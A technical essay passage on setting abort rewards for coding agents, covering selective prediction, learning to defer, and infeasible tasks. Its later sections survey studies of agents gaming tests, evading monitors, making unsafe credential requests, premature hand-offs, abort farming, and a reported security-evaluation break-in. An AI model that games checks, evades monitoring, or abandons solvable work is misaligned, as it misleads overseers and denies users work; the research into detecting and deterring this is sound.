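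Suppose the developer draws 400 tasks from the evenly spread queue, wants at least 80% of attempts to succeed, and accepts a δ of 10%. Each of the nine rounds is allotted 10%/9, or 1.11%. The bound on the failure rate is below 20% exactly when a true failure rate of 20% would produce the observed number of failures or fewer less than 1.11% of the time. *Learn then Test* (2021), a later method for the same problem, also relies on exact binomial probabilities. The table assumes that the agent's success estimates are accurate and that failures occur about as often as expected.

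| Round | Tasks attempted | Failures | Chance of so few failures at a true rate of 20% | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 97% | Higher |
| 2 | 100 | 12 | 2.5% | Higher |
| 3 | 50 | 3 | 0.57% | Lower |
| 4 | 75 | 7 | 1.04% | Lower |
| 5 | 87 | 9 | 1.25% | Higher |
| 6 | 81 | 8 | 1.15% | Higher |
| 7 | 78 | 8 | 1.7% | Higher |
| 8 | 76 | 7 | 0.91% | Lower |
| 9 | 77 | 7 | 0.80% | Stop |

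The algorithm returns the 77th-highest success estimate, about 0.81, with a bound of 19.4%. If the agent acts on these estimates, an abort reward of 0.81 reproduces the threshold. With known probabilities, a reward of 0.6 would have been enough. The developer asked for 80% success and got a policy that succeeds about 90% of the time, at 19% coverage instead of 40%. Coverage is lower because the algorithm had only 400 tasks to learn from.

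The search also missed a slightly better threshold. If the top 82 tasks contained 8 failures, a threshold that attempted all 82 would have passed the test, but the algorithm never tried it. A binary search can skip a passing threshold because a sample's failure rate can rise or fall as the threshold drops. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) studies a different procedure, which picks the lowest threshold that controls the risk.

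A 90% target probably could not be certified with this sample. To certify it with no failures, the agent would have to solve at least its 43 most promising tasks in a row, and about two of those would be expected to fail on this queue.

Larger samples reduce the loss. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 images to set a threshold for a classifier with a target of 2% errors and a δ of 0.1%. The classifier accepted 85% of a separate set of test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured how sample size affects coverage for another image classifier. With a 5% error target, the certified coverage was 71% with 250 labelled images, 81% with 500 and 85% with 1,000. Even with 1,000 images, the observed error was about 2%, still well below the target, partly because the bounds had to hold for 315 candidate rules at once.

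Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, adapted the method to GPT-4o's solutions to a set of programming problems. They set a target of at most 30% errors and used the average log-probability of the program's tokens as the confidence score. They counted a program as correct if it gave the right output on at least 65% of the automatically generated tests, which is a lenient standard. Errors fell from 43% to 22% of submitted programs, but the model submitted a program for only 34% of the problems, so the share of all problems with a correct submission dropped from about 57% to 26%. With a weaker model, CodeLlama 13B, the method found no threshold that met the target, which they attribute to a poor confidence score.

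The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, because Geifman and El-Yaniv assume nothing about the score. Their algorithm uses only the score's ranking of the cases, so an overconfident agent that ranks tasks well, like Agent C in the earlier example, would get a higher threshold. If the ranking is bad, the algorithm may find no useful threshold, and its bound can be far from the target.

### Why the price expires

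The guarantee assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution as the sample and that the agent does not change. Neither assumption holds for long in a software project, and training is meant to change the agent.

Suppose the developer uses an abort reward of 0.8 to get a 90% success rate, and then the 100 easiest tasks disappear from the queue, perhaps because a cheaper tool handles them. The agent still attempts every task with a solve probability above 0.8, but those probabilities now all lie between 0.8 and 0.9, and it solves only 85% of the tasks it attempts. No abort reward can restore the 90% rate, because no remaining task has a solve probability that high.

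The abort reward may also need to change when the agent improves. Suppose a developer set it to 0.2 to keep aborts at 20%, and training then halves the chance of failure on every task, so that solve probabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The agent now attempts every task and fails 25% of them. Raising the abort reward to 0.6 would bring aborts back to 20%, using the engineers' spare capacity, and cut the failure rate among attempted tasks to 20%.

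Training on the abort reward makes this harder, because each update changes both the agent's solve probabilities and its success estimates. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes conditions under which a model trained with a penalty for errors gradually stops answering altogether. Runs sampled before training can't provide a guarantee for the trained agent, so the developer needs runs from the trained agent on tasks it has not trained on.

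If those runs need a different threshold, a developer who has trained the old one into the agent may have to retrain the agent. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a model trained with a fixed penalty generally has to be retrained or replaced when errors become more or less harmful. Keeping the threshold outside the agent, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do, and comparing it with the agent's success estimate before each task takes much less work.

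An abort reward based on the value of the fallback stays correct for longer than one chosen to hit a target success rate or abort rate. If handing a task to an engineer is worth 0.6 of a solved task, the right abort reward remains 0.6 when the queue gets harder or the agent improves, although the success rate and the abort rate will both change.

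## When the value of an abort differs from task to task

The value of handing off a task depends on how well the person who receives it is likely to do it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that looks for melanoma and can pass a case to a doctor. The model does badly on melanomas without pigment, so with a fixed penalty for passing, it would pass those cases on. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model's uncertain answer is better to use. A coding agent's fallback also handles some repairs better than others, so the right abort reward can differ between repairs.

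### Comparing the agent with its fallback

Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced, covers the case where the value of an abort differs from task to task. They proved that a fixed rejection penalty is the special case in which the outside decision-maker has the same loss on every input.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best rule for this setting. When all errors are equally bad, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that input. The framework also allows a penalty for asking the expert that can vary with the input.

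For a coding agent, write e for the probability that the fallback solves the task, and k for the fallback's cost as a fraction of what a solved task is worth. Handing the task over is then worth e − k, and the agent should abort when

p < e − k.

If e − k is the same for every task, this is the fixed threshold again, with r = e − k.

The agent has to make this comparison using only the information it has. An engineer may remember why a strange-looking function was written that way, and the agent needs to recognize the kinds of task where such knowledge helps, even if it lacks the knowledge itself. If it can't tell two kinds of task apart, the best it can do is use their average hand-over value for both.

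### A price in dollars

Suppose a solved task is worth $100, and an engineer solves 95% of such tasks at a cost of $60 each. Handing a task to the engineer is worth 0.95 × $100 − $60 = $35, so the abort reward should be 0.35. An agent with a 50% chance of solving the task should attempt it, even though the engineer is almost twice as likely to succeed, because the attempt is worth $50.

A developer who compared success rates without the cost would set the abort reward at 0.95. On the evenly spread queue of 1,000 tasks, the agent would then hand over 950, and the whole system would earn about $38,000. With an abort reward of 0.35, it would earn about $56,000.

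If the engineer solved only half of these tasks, each hand-over would lose $10. The developer should then drop aborted tasks instead of handing them over, and set the abort reward to 0.

The $35 calculation also assumes that a failed attempt is worth nothing. That is right if the failure has no further consequences. If it does, the general threshold formula from earlier, (a − f) / (s − f), accounts for them.

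| What follows a failed attempt | Value of the failed attempt | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries again | $0 | 0.35 |
| The bad patch does $20 of damage, and nobody tries again | −$20 | 0.46 |
| The engineer takes over at once | $35 | 0 |
| The engineer takes over after $10 of diagnosis | $25 | 0.13 |

When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each threshold is also the abort reward. If the tests catch every failure and the engineer then steps in, the agent loses nothing by trying first, apart from the time and compute the attempt takes. Aborts are worth much more when the tests miss bad patches. So two teams with the same engineer at the same salary could need very different abort rewards, depending on how good their tests are.

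### What a single price loses

Suppose instead that 500 of the tasks are in a part of the codebase the engineer knows well and 500 are elsewhere. The engineer solves 95% of the first kind and 65% of the second. Each repair still costs $60, so a hand-over is worth 0.35 for the first kind and 0.05 for the second. The agent's solve probabilities are evenly spread within each kind. A developer who ignores the difference would set a single abort reward of 0.2, the average.

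| | Familiar code | Unfamiliar code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a hand-over | 0.35 | 0.05 | |
| Aborts with separate prices | 175 | 25 | 200 |
| Aborts with a single price of 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| System value with separate prices | 280.6 | 250.6 | 531.2 |
| System value with a single price | 275 | 245 | 520 |

The single price loses the equivalent of about 11 solved tasks, or $1,125. That is only 2% of the total, but it is more than a third of what the engineer adds, because attempting every task would already have earned the equivalent of 500 solved tasks. The engineer gets 200 tasks either way, so the abort rate does not show the problem.

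If the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss per task is half the square of the gap between the abort reward and the true value of an abort, here 0.15²/2. A gap of 0.05 would lose only about one solved task per 1,000 tasks, so it probably isn't worth much effort to remove.

The gap matters more when the engineer's time is limited. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) lets the designer cap the share of cases that go to the human. Suppose the engineer can take only 100 tasks from this queue. The best policy adds $15 to the price of the engineer's time, which lowers the two hand-over values to 0.20 and −0.10. The agent then aborts 100 repairs in familiar code and none elsewhere, for a system value of 525. A single abort reward of 0.1 also produces 100 aborts, but half of them are in unfamiliar code, and the system value is 515.

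A single abort reward can still work when the value of the fallback varies from task to task. Engineers tend to struggle with the same tasks as agents, so suppose the engineer costs $45 per task and has a success rate that rises steadily from 60% on tasks the agent never solves to 100% on tasks it always solves. If p is the agent's chance of solving a task, a hand-over is worth 0.15 + 0.4p, which equals p at 0.25. A fixed abort reward of 0.25 therefore gives exactly the right decisions. This reward is hard to measure because it depends on the engineer's 70% success rate on the marginal tasks, where attempting and aborting are worth the same. Using the engineer's 80% success rate on the whole queue would give a reward of 0.35, and using the 65% rate on tasks the agent should abort would give 0.20.

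### How a system learns to defer

A developer seldom knows how likely the fallback is to succeed on each task, so researchers train the deferral rule on past cases for which they have both the right answer and the expert's answer. Ideally, training would minimize the system's error count, which includes the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the rest. But the count usually stays the same when the model's parameters change slightly, and it jumps when a decision flips, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow. Researchers instead minimize a surrogate loss, a smoother function that should lead to the same decisions.

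Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate takes an ordinary classifier and adds one output for deferring. A softmax turns all the outputs into shares that sum to 1. The loss on a single case is

−log(share of the correct label) − [1 if the expert is right, otherwise 0] × log(share of deferring).

Training pushes up the correct label's share, and only when the expert is right does it also push up the share for deferring, which then competes with the label's.

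Over many similar cases, this loss is lowest when each label's share is its probability divided by 1 + e and the share for deferring is e/(1 + e). Suppose a case has two possible labels, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If the expert is right 80% of the time (e = 0.8), the labels' shares are 0.33 and 0.22 and the share for deferring is 0.44, so the system defers, as the rule requires. If the expert is right half the time (e = 0.5), the shares are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, so the model answers, which also follows the rule.

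A coding agent has no fixed list of labels, but *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of learning to defer that can work without one. It treats the model as one more expert and trains only a router to choose among the experts. Each expert's cost on a case is its error plus its fee. The loss weights the log of the router's share for each expert by C minus that expert's cost, where C is the highest possible cost.

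If the $60 engineer fails, the cost is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so C = 1.6. The engineer's weight is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, and the agent's is 1.6 after a success and 0.6 after a failure. The averages are 0.95 for the engineer and 0.6 + p for the agent. The router picks the larger average, so it hands over when p < 0.35, the same threshold as before.

### What consistency guarantees

Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate loss is consistent, which means that a system that minimizes it also makes the best possible deferral decisions. The proof assumes that the system can use any function and that it minimizes the loss over the true distribution of cases, not a finite sample.

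In practice, training only gets the surrogate near its minimum. Montreuil and colleagues bound the resulting loss in decision quality by 2√(C × u), where u is how far the surrogate is from its minimum. To guarantee decisions within 0.01 of the best in the engineer example, u would have to be below about 0.000016. Training will often do better than this worst case, but the guarantee is of little use for predicting how well a particular router will perform.

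Real models also can't represent every function. Mozannar and colleagues built a problem in which a linear classifier and a linear rejector together make no errors, and the earlier methods they tested all failed to find a good pair. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can reliably find even a pair with an error rate just under 50%, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most researchers doubt. Their own surrogate has a zero-error pair at its minimum whenever one exists, but they couldn't tell whether it was also consistent in Mozannar and Sontag's sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, and found losses with both properties for more general costs.

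The choice of method can matter a lot when data is limited. Mozannar and Sontag compared their surrogate with a system that trains a classifier and a separate model of the expert, then goes with whichever is more confident. With 2,000 training images, their method reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the separate models.

In the same experiments, a classifier trained with a loss based on Madras and colleagues' approach learned never to defer. Its loss on the training images shrank towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so deferring looked worse and worse. I expect a similar risk for coding agents trained repeatedly on the same repairs, since their success on those repairs overstates their chances on new ones.

 

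Paying an expert to answer every training case is expensive. Mozannar and Sontag tried a cheaper method on an image dataset with human answers for only 5,000 images. They trained a model to predict when the humans would be wrong and used its predictions to fill in the other 50,000. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the method that compares confidence. A developer could similarly pay engineers for a few hundred repairs and estimate the engineers' success on the remaining tasks.

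An agent trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need a surrogate loss, because its average reward changes smoothly with its probability of aborting, which gives training a gradient to follow. But each run reveals the reward for only one choice, whereas training with a surrogate loss uses both the model's and the expert's results on the same case.

### Several fallbacks and their fees

Many teams could send an aborted task to either a stronger model or an engineer. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* extends the surrogate to this case and gives each expert a cost, which can include both its errors and a fixed fee. The best router picks the expert with the lowest expected loss plus fee, so an abort is worth the highest e − k among the fallbacks. If a stronger model solves half of the tasks and charges $5 per task, sending it a task is worth $45, compared with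 $35 for the engineer, so the abort reward should be 0.45. If the stronger model's chance of solving a task is below 40%, the engineer is the better choice.

The stronger model might also be able to hand the task on to the engineer. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol et al., 2026) studies such chains, in which costs add up and each decision has to allow for what later stages will do. It works backwards from the last stage, and the same method gives the first agent's abort reward here. Suppose the stronger model's solve probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and it knows the probability for each task. It attempts tasks with a probability above 0.35 and passes on the rest. This is worth 0.56 on average, or 0.51 after its $5 fee, so the first agent's abort reward should be 0.51. That is probably too high in practice, because tasks that are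 hard for one model tend to be hard for another.

When a system has two decisions to make, a plausible-looking training loss can teach it the wrong choice. Montreuil and colleagues consider a router that picks an expert and also decides whether to acquire extra information for that expert. In one of their examples, expert 1 has a penalty of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while expert 2 has a penalty of 0.20 either way, so the right choice is expert 1 without the information. But a loss that multiplies a term for each decision in effect scores the experts at 0.60 and 0.40, so training favors expert 2 because expert 1's score includes the high penalty of an option the router would never use.

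Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) give losses for training a predictor and its deferral rule together, and for training only the rule while the predictor stays fixed. Most of this work assumes the set of experts doesn't change. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers changing sets of experts, such as when a team replaces its fallback model.

### Tasks that nobody can complete

The engineer's 95% success rate applies to feasible tasks. On an infeasible task, the engineer spends $60 and solves nothing. If a task is 90% likely to be feasible, handing it over without comment is worth 0.9 × $35 − 0.1 × $60 = $25.50. At 50%, it loses $12.50. Correctly reporting that a task is infeasible is more useful than handing it over without comment, because the report can save the engineer's time and prompt someone to change the request.

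Let q be the probability that the task is feasible, and s the agent's probability of solving it if it is, so that p = qs. Suppose an abort pays a₁ when the task is infeasible and a₀ when it is feasible. An honest attempt is better when

qs > (1 − q) × a₁ + q × a₀.

With a flat reward r, a₁ = a₀ = r and the condition becomes s > r/q. If the developer rewards only correct reports, a₀ = 0 and the condition becomes s > a₁ × (1 − q)/q. The table compares a flat reward of 0.3 with a reward of 0.6 for correct reports only.

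| Chance that the task is feasible | Flat reward of 0.3: attempt if s is above | 0.6 for correct reports only: attempt if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both schemes give the same threshold when a task is 50% likely to be feasible, but they can lead to opposite choices on hard tasks. Suppose a repair is 90% likely to be feasible, and the agent solves it 20% of the time when it is. An attempt then earns 0.18 on average. The flat reward for an abort is 0.3, so the agent aborts. If the scheme rewards only correct reports of infeasibility, an abort earns 0.06 on average, so the agent makes the attempt and saves its aborts for tasks that may be impossible.

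This helps if the developer wants to find broken requests. It doesn't prevent hopeless attempts at feasible tasks, because an agent that is sure a task is feasible will try it even with a 1% chance of success. A developer who wants both kinds of abort can offer two actions, one that hands the task over for a reward equal to the fallback's value and one that reports the task as infeasible and is rewarded only if the report is correct. To reward correct reports, the developer has to know which training tasks are infeasible, which usually means building some on purpose.

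### Separate rewards for "unsolvable" and "too hard"

In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with two such actions, using a method called UnsolvableRL. The training set had 348 solvable and 289 unsolvable problems, including logic puzzles, mazes and competition mathematics. Programs confirmed that the unsolvable puzzles had no solution. To create unsolvable mathematics problems, a language model planted contradictions in solvable ones, and language models checked the results.

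| Response | Reward if the problem is solvable | Reward if it is unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | (none exists) |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | 1 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | λ(τ − β) | λ(τ − β) |

The reward for "unsolvable" fits the formula above, with a₁ = 1 and a₀ = −0.5. Peng and colleagues chose the penalty with a weak model in mind that solves only 10% of solvable problems. Without the penalty, such a model gains expected reward by declaring a problem unsolvable whenever the probability that it is unsolvable exceeds 9%. The penalty raises this threshold to 37.5%.

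In the last row, β is the share of correct answers in a group of attempts, τ is a target accuracy and λ is a weight. The reward for refusing is higher on harder problems. If β equals the model's solve probability p, refusing is better when p < λτ/(1 + λ), which is still a fixed threshold. But refusals count as not correct, so they lower β and raise the reward for refusing. If the model refused on every attempt, β would be 0, and each refusal would receive a reward of λτ even on an easy problem. The trained models avoided this outcome, refusing on about 7% of all problems.

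The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Solvable problems answered correctly | Unsolvable problems detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 38.8% |
| 120 steps, solvable problems only, no penalty | 57.7% | 62.6% |
| 120 steps, both kinds of problem, no penalty | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| 120 steps, both kinds of problem, with penalty | 62.6% | 81.5% |
| 320 steps, both kinds of problem, with penalty | 69.4% | 87.5% |

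Training on solvable problems alone produced 14 of the 19 points gained on solvable problems in the first 120 steps, so most of that gain came from ordinary practice. Adding unsolvable problems mainly improved detection. Adding the penalty produced slightly more correct answers and slightly fewer detections, as the formula predicts, but the main experiments used a single training run each, so differences of two or three points could be chance. In a separate 40-step test, increasing the penalty from 0.5 to 2 reduced detection from 75.8% to 69.4%.

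When the penalty was used with a training set that had no unsolvable problems, a smaller model's detection of such problems fell from 68.8% to 4.2%. The model had 1.7 billion parameters. Because q is 1 for every problem in such a training set, an "unsolvable" response always loses half a point, and the model learns never to give it. A developer who penalizes false infeasibility reports on a set of ordinary repairs with known fixes should expect the same result.

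Detection also depended heavily on the type of problem. The fully trained 4-billion-parameter model detected 89% to 99% of the unsolvable puzzles and mazes, but only 40% of the unsolvable mathematics problems, up from 15% before training. Infeasible repairs are probably more like the mathematics problems, because the contradiction tends to be in a written request rather than in a grid or graph that the model can search.

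## How the abort reward competes with exploiting the tests

A coding agent trained on tests often has a third choice besides an honest attempt and an abort. It can exploit the tests, which means making them pass without meeting the specification. The abort reward has to compete with the reward for exploitation.

### The three-way choice

Write u for the probability that an exploit makes the tests pass, d for the probability that the developer's checks catch it, and k for the penalty when they do. An exploit that escapes the checks earns 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, while one that the checks catch earns −k. If the chance of getting caught doesn't depend on whether the tests pass, the average reward for exploiting is

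h = (1 − d) × u − d × k.

The agent picks the option with the highest expected reward, so it aborts only when the abort reward r is greater than both the solve probability p and the expected reward h from exploiting the tests. If r is below h, the agent never aborts. It attempts the tasks with p above h and exploits the tests on the rest, so raising r from 0 to just under h doesn't change its behaviour.

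Suppose an exploit works 80% of the time, the checks catch 30% of exploits, and there is no penalty. Then h = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If a developer sets the abort reward to 0.3 to get honest attempts on every task with p of at least 0.3, the agent never aborts, because 0.3 is less than h. An abort reward of 0.57 ends the exploitation, but the agent then also abandons every task with p below 0.57. The table shows the effect on the evenly spread queue of 1,000 tasks.

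| Abort reward | Value of exploiting, h | Honest attempts | Honestly solved | Exploited | Aborted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 440 | 343 | 560 | 0 |
| 0.57 | 0.56 | 430 | 338 | 0 | 570 |
| 0.3 | below 0.3 | 700 | 455 | 0 | 300 |

In the first row, about 314 of the exploits pass the tests unnoticed and make up nearly half of the 657 apparent successes the developer sees.

If the fallback is worth 0.3 per task, the third row gives the highest system value, 545 solved tasks. Setting the abort reward above 0.3, as in the second row, lowers this to about 509. Leaving the exploitation in place lowers it to 343, even if the fake solutions do no damage. A developer who can't reduce h is therefore better off setting the abort reward above the fallback's value, provided the fallback can handle 570 tasks instead of 300.

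An 80% success rate for exploits is realistic when the agent can see and edit the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the specification, so any pass must be an exploit. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered SWE-bench tasks, so u must have been at least 0.76 there, but it passed only 2.9% of a set of altered programming-contest problems. A single value of h can't describe both sets, and an abort reward that beats exploitation on one kind of task may fail on another.

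### Making exploitation pay less

To bring h below the abort reward, the developer needs a detection rate of

d > (u − r) / (u + k).

With u = 0.8 and r = 0.3, the checks must catch more than 62.5% of exploits if there is no penalty. If they catch only 30%, a penalty of about 0.87 is enough. With a penalty of 5, catching 9% is enough.

Restricting access to the tests lowers u. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, exploitation fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved honest performance, though other exploits still worked. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a similar limit in training for repair tasks. Closing known loopholes beforehand helps, but the agent may find unanticipated shortcuts as it improves, so a second language model also monitors its behaviour during each training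 run.

Such monitoring raises d by an amount that depends on the task. The language models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of successful exploits on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on repairs that spanned several files. With u = 0.8 and no penalty, h is 0.46 at 42% detection and 0.28 at 65%. Those monitors date from 2025, and newer models may catch more.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested penalties on arithmetic puzzles that a model could either solve or pass by tampering with the surrounding files. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on example solutions, about 1.2% of which involved tampering. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model exploited up to 96% of the puzzles. They then repeated the training with a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for every exploit. Exploitation fell below 20%, larger penalties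 worked better, and honest solving recovered.

Even with the largest penalty, a successful exploit earned 0.25, while a failed honest attempt earned 0. A perfect reward maximizer would therefore have kept exploiting the puzzles it couldn't solve. An abort reward above 0.25 would have given it a better option on those puzzles, without discouraging honest attempts at the ones it could usually solve. Penalties and abort rewards work well together because the penalty lowers h, so a smaller abort reward is enough.

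The formula also assumes that the agent knows how to exploit the tests. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models without the example solutions, six never learned to tamper, although tampering would have earned the full reward on every puzzle. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes tries. A low abort reward may therefore seem to work until the agent finds an exploit that works.

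A very large penalty can deter exploits even when few are detected, but it also discourages honest attempts if the monitor sometimes flags them by mistake. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 3% of honest attempts, and each flag replaces the normal reward with the penalty. An honest attempt with success probability p is then worth 0.97p − 0.03k, where k is the size of the penalty. With an abort reward of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.87, the success probability needed to justify an honest attempt rises slightly, from 0.30 to 0.34. With a penalty of 5, it rises to 0.46, and the agent abandons many of the tasks the developer wanted it to try.

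If the monitor is also in training, d can change in response to the penalty. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability and severity of punishment. The paper's model adds an auditor that earns a reward for catching bad work and loses some reward for each audit. When the solver behaves well, the auditor catches less and has less reason to audit. At equilibrium, a larger penalty for the solver lowers the audit rate but leaves the share of honest work unchanged, because that share depends only on the auditor's rewards. This equilibrium is unstable, so the paper adjusts both the solver's and the auditor's rewards during training. A developer who uses a fixed monitor avoids this feedback, although the agent may still learn to evade the monitor.

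### Exits that pay nothing

According to the formula, an agent with any profitable exploit should never choose an abort action that earns no reward. Experiments on already trained models contradict this. Zhong and colleagues told agents to submit a fixed phrase if they found errors in the task. Submitting it ended the run and flagged the task for human intervention, but earned no reward. On repair tasks with contradictory tests, the rate of exploitation fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. All three models are now old.

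*Knowing When to Stop* reports a larger and more recent test on its benchmark, ImpasseBench, with 19,371 runs by eight models. The researchers took 102 solvable repair tasks and broke the environment in one of twelve ways, for example by making the source code unreadable. When only outside help could fix the problem, the agents usually had enough evidence to know this after seven or eight steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used the entire budget of 80 steps.

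When agents had a tool that ended the run and sent a ticket to a human, only 6.7% of runs exhausted the budget. The share of runs with an unsafe request after the evidence was clear, such as an attempt to obtain credentials or disable tests, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Even without the tool, the agents could end a run honestly by submitting their work as unverified. But the tool came with instructions to hand over problems that they couldn't fix, and the experiment doesn't separate the tool's effect from that of the instructions.

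The models responded very differently. Kimi K2.5 exhausted its budget 73 percentage points less often, while Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a ticket in only 19.7% of the runs that needed one. On a separate set of tasks, automatic reminders of the evidence raised Qwen3-Coder's escalation rate from 16.3% to 42.5%, again without any reward. Its success rate on unbroken tasks hardly changed.

The tool also led agents to hand off too early in ten runs. In each, the agent escalated a temporary fault that a retry would have cleared, and submitted no repair. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Among tickets for problems that did need outside help, about 36% didn't fully describe the agent's progress, which leaves the engineer to reconstruct it and makes the abort less useful.

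An agent may also recognize that it should use an available exit and still carry on, as Chen and colleagues found with the blocked terminal tasks in *Agentic Self-Awareness*. They then searched for better harnesses (the prompts and control software around the model) without changing the model's weights. On the terminal tasks used for the search, the rate of proper aborts rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. In a parallel experiment, the rate on new customer-service tasks stayed at 8 out of 32. Obstacles that appeared only after work had begun were the hardest in both settings.

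### Permission or price

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, separated the effect of an exit from that of a written rule. Eight models attempted nine programming problems that had faulty tests or checkers. The models had a reporting tool, a policy that prohibited exploiting the tests, both, or neither.

| What the agents had | Runs with exploitation |
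|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The policy reduced test exploitation more than the tool did, and the two together reduced it most. The agents still solved about half of the problems, so they weren't simply giving up. But Gemini 3.5 Flash exploited the tests more often with the tool alone than with neither the tool nor the policy. Nine problems are also too few to establish how well the result applies to other faults.

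A plain statement of what the developer wants reduced test exploitation more than a warning about monitoring did. An agent weighing payoffs should have responded only to the warning, because only the warning raises its estimate of d. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 sixty tasks that no honest solution could pass, and it exploited the tests on 22. A notice that an AI reviewer would read the transcript cut this to 8, and a sentence prohibiting the exploit cut it to 1. Neither measurably changed the agent's success on the original, solvable tasks.

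*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. GPT-5.6 exploited the tests in 86% of runs. Telling the agents that a human auditor would review every file change had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. In a follow-up, Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, and none of the seven models exploited the tests in 280 runs. The original instructions had told the agents to follow the specification, but also that a task would be accepted when all its tests passed. Some of the apparent cheating may therefore have been a reasonable reading of contradictory instructions, which no abort reward would address.

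Clear instructions don't always stop agents from exploiting shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified the final solution as an exploit in 57% of their verdicts. Adding a rule about valid solutions to the prompt did not reliably reduce exploitation, and DeepSeek V4 Pro exploited the shortcuts 8.3 percentage points more often with the rule. Because the shortcuts were optional, the agents weren't necessarily stuck, so permission to stop would probably have helped less than it did on impossible tasks.

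These experiments suggest that an exit can reduce exploitation by giving the agent permission to stop, even when payoffs don't change. If a developer adds an abort action and a reward for it at the same time and exploitation falls, they can't attribute the drop to the reward, because exploitation might have fallen just as much with a reward of 0. To measure the reward's effect, they would have to compare several abort rewards while keeping the tool and its instructions the same.

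The abort reward matters more during training, when successful exploits make further exploits more likely. An agent may choose an abort action with a reward of 0 at first, then shift to exploits as training continues. Instructions alone may not be a good substitute for adjusting rewards. When Khalifa and colleagues prohibited tampering in the prompt throughout training, exploitation stayed low, but honest solving fell to zero under the stricter wording and settled near 40% under the milder one. Penalties for tampering allowed honest solving to keep improving.

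OpenAI appears to favour rewarding agents for stopping. In July 2026, its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in which some tasks were impossible as configured. Gomez reports that OpenAI, in its own analysis, listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as a contributing pattern and proposed rewarding agents in training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

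### Collecting abort rewards on solvable tasks

An agent can also abuse the abort action by collecting the reward on tasks it could have solved, which is abort farming. An agent that has accurate estimates of its solve probabilities and maximizes its reward never aborts a task with p above r, so in the basic model farming means the developer set r too high. For example, raising r from 0.3 to 0.57 to deter exploitation makes the agent abort another 270 tasks, about 117 of which it would have solved.

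Even when the abort reward is set correctly, agents can farm it if the scoring accepts bad aborts. Suppose a correct report that a task is infeasible earns a reward of 0.6, a false report that is caught gets a penalty of 0.5, and the checker accepts 70% of false reports. The expected reward for a false report is then 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.27, so an agent will file one on any feasible task that it has less than a 27% chance of solving, unless an exploit has a higher expected reward. This is the same formula as for exploiting the tests, with the report checker in place of the tests.

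The checker should also confirm that the agent itself decided to abort. Chen and colleagues tried a harness that wrote the abandonment record whenever it detected an obstacle. A simple scoring rule counted 53 of 64 tasks as proper aborts, although the agent had written none of the records. Training on that score would reward the agent for whatever it did before the harness wrote the record.

Developers sometimes reward abstention without intending to. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a reward that measured surface features of its text. The model learned to write at length without committing to an answer. The paper proves that this is the best policy whenever such a reward does not penalize abstaining. Abstaining was in effect how the model exploited the reward, so raising the reward for abstaining would have made the problem worse.

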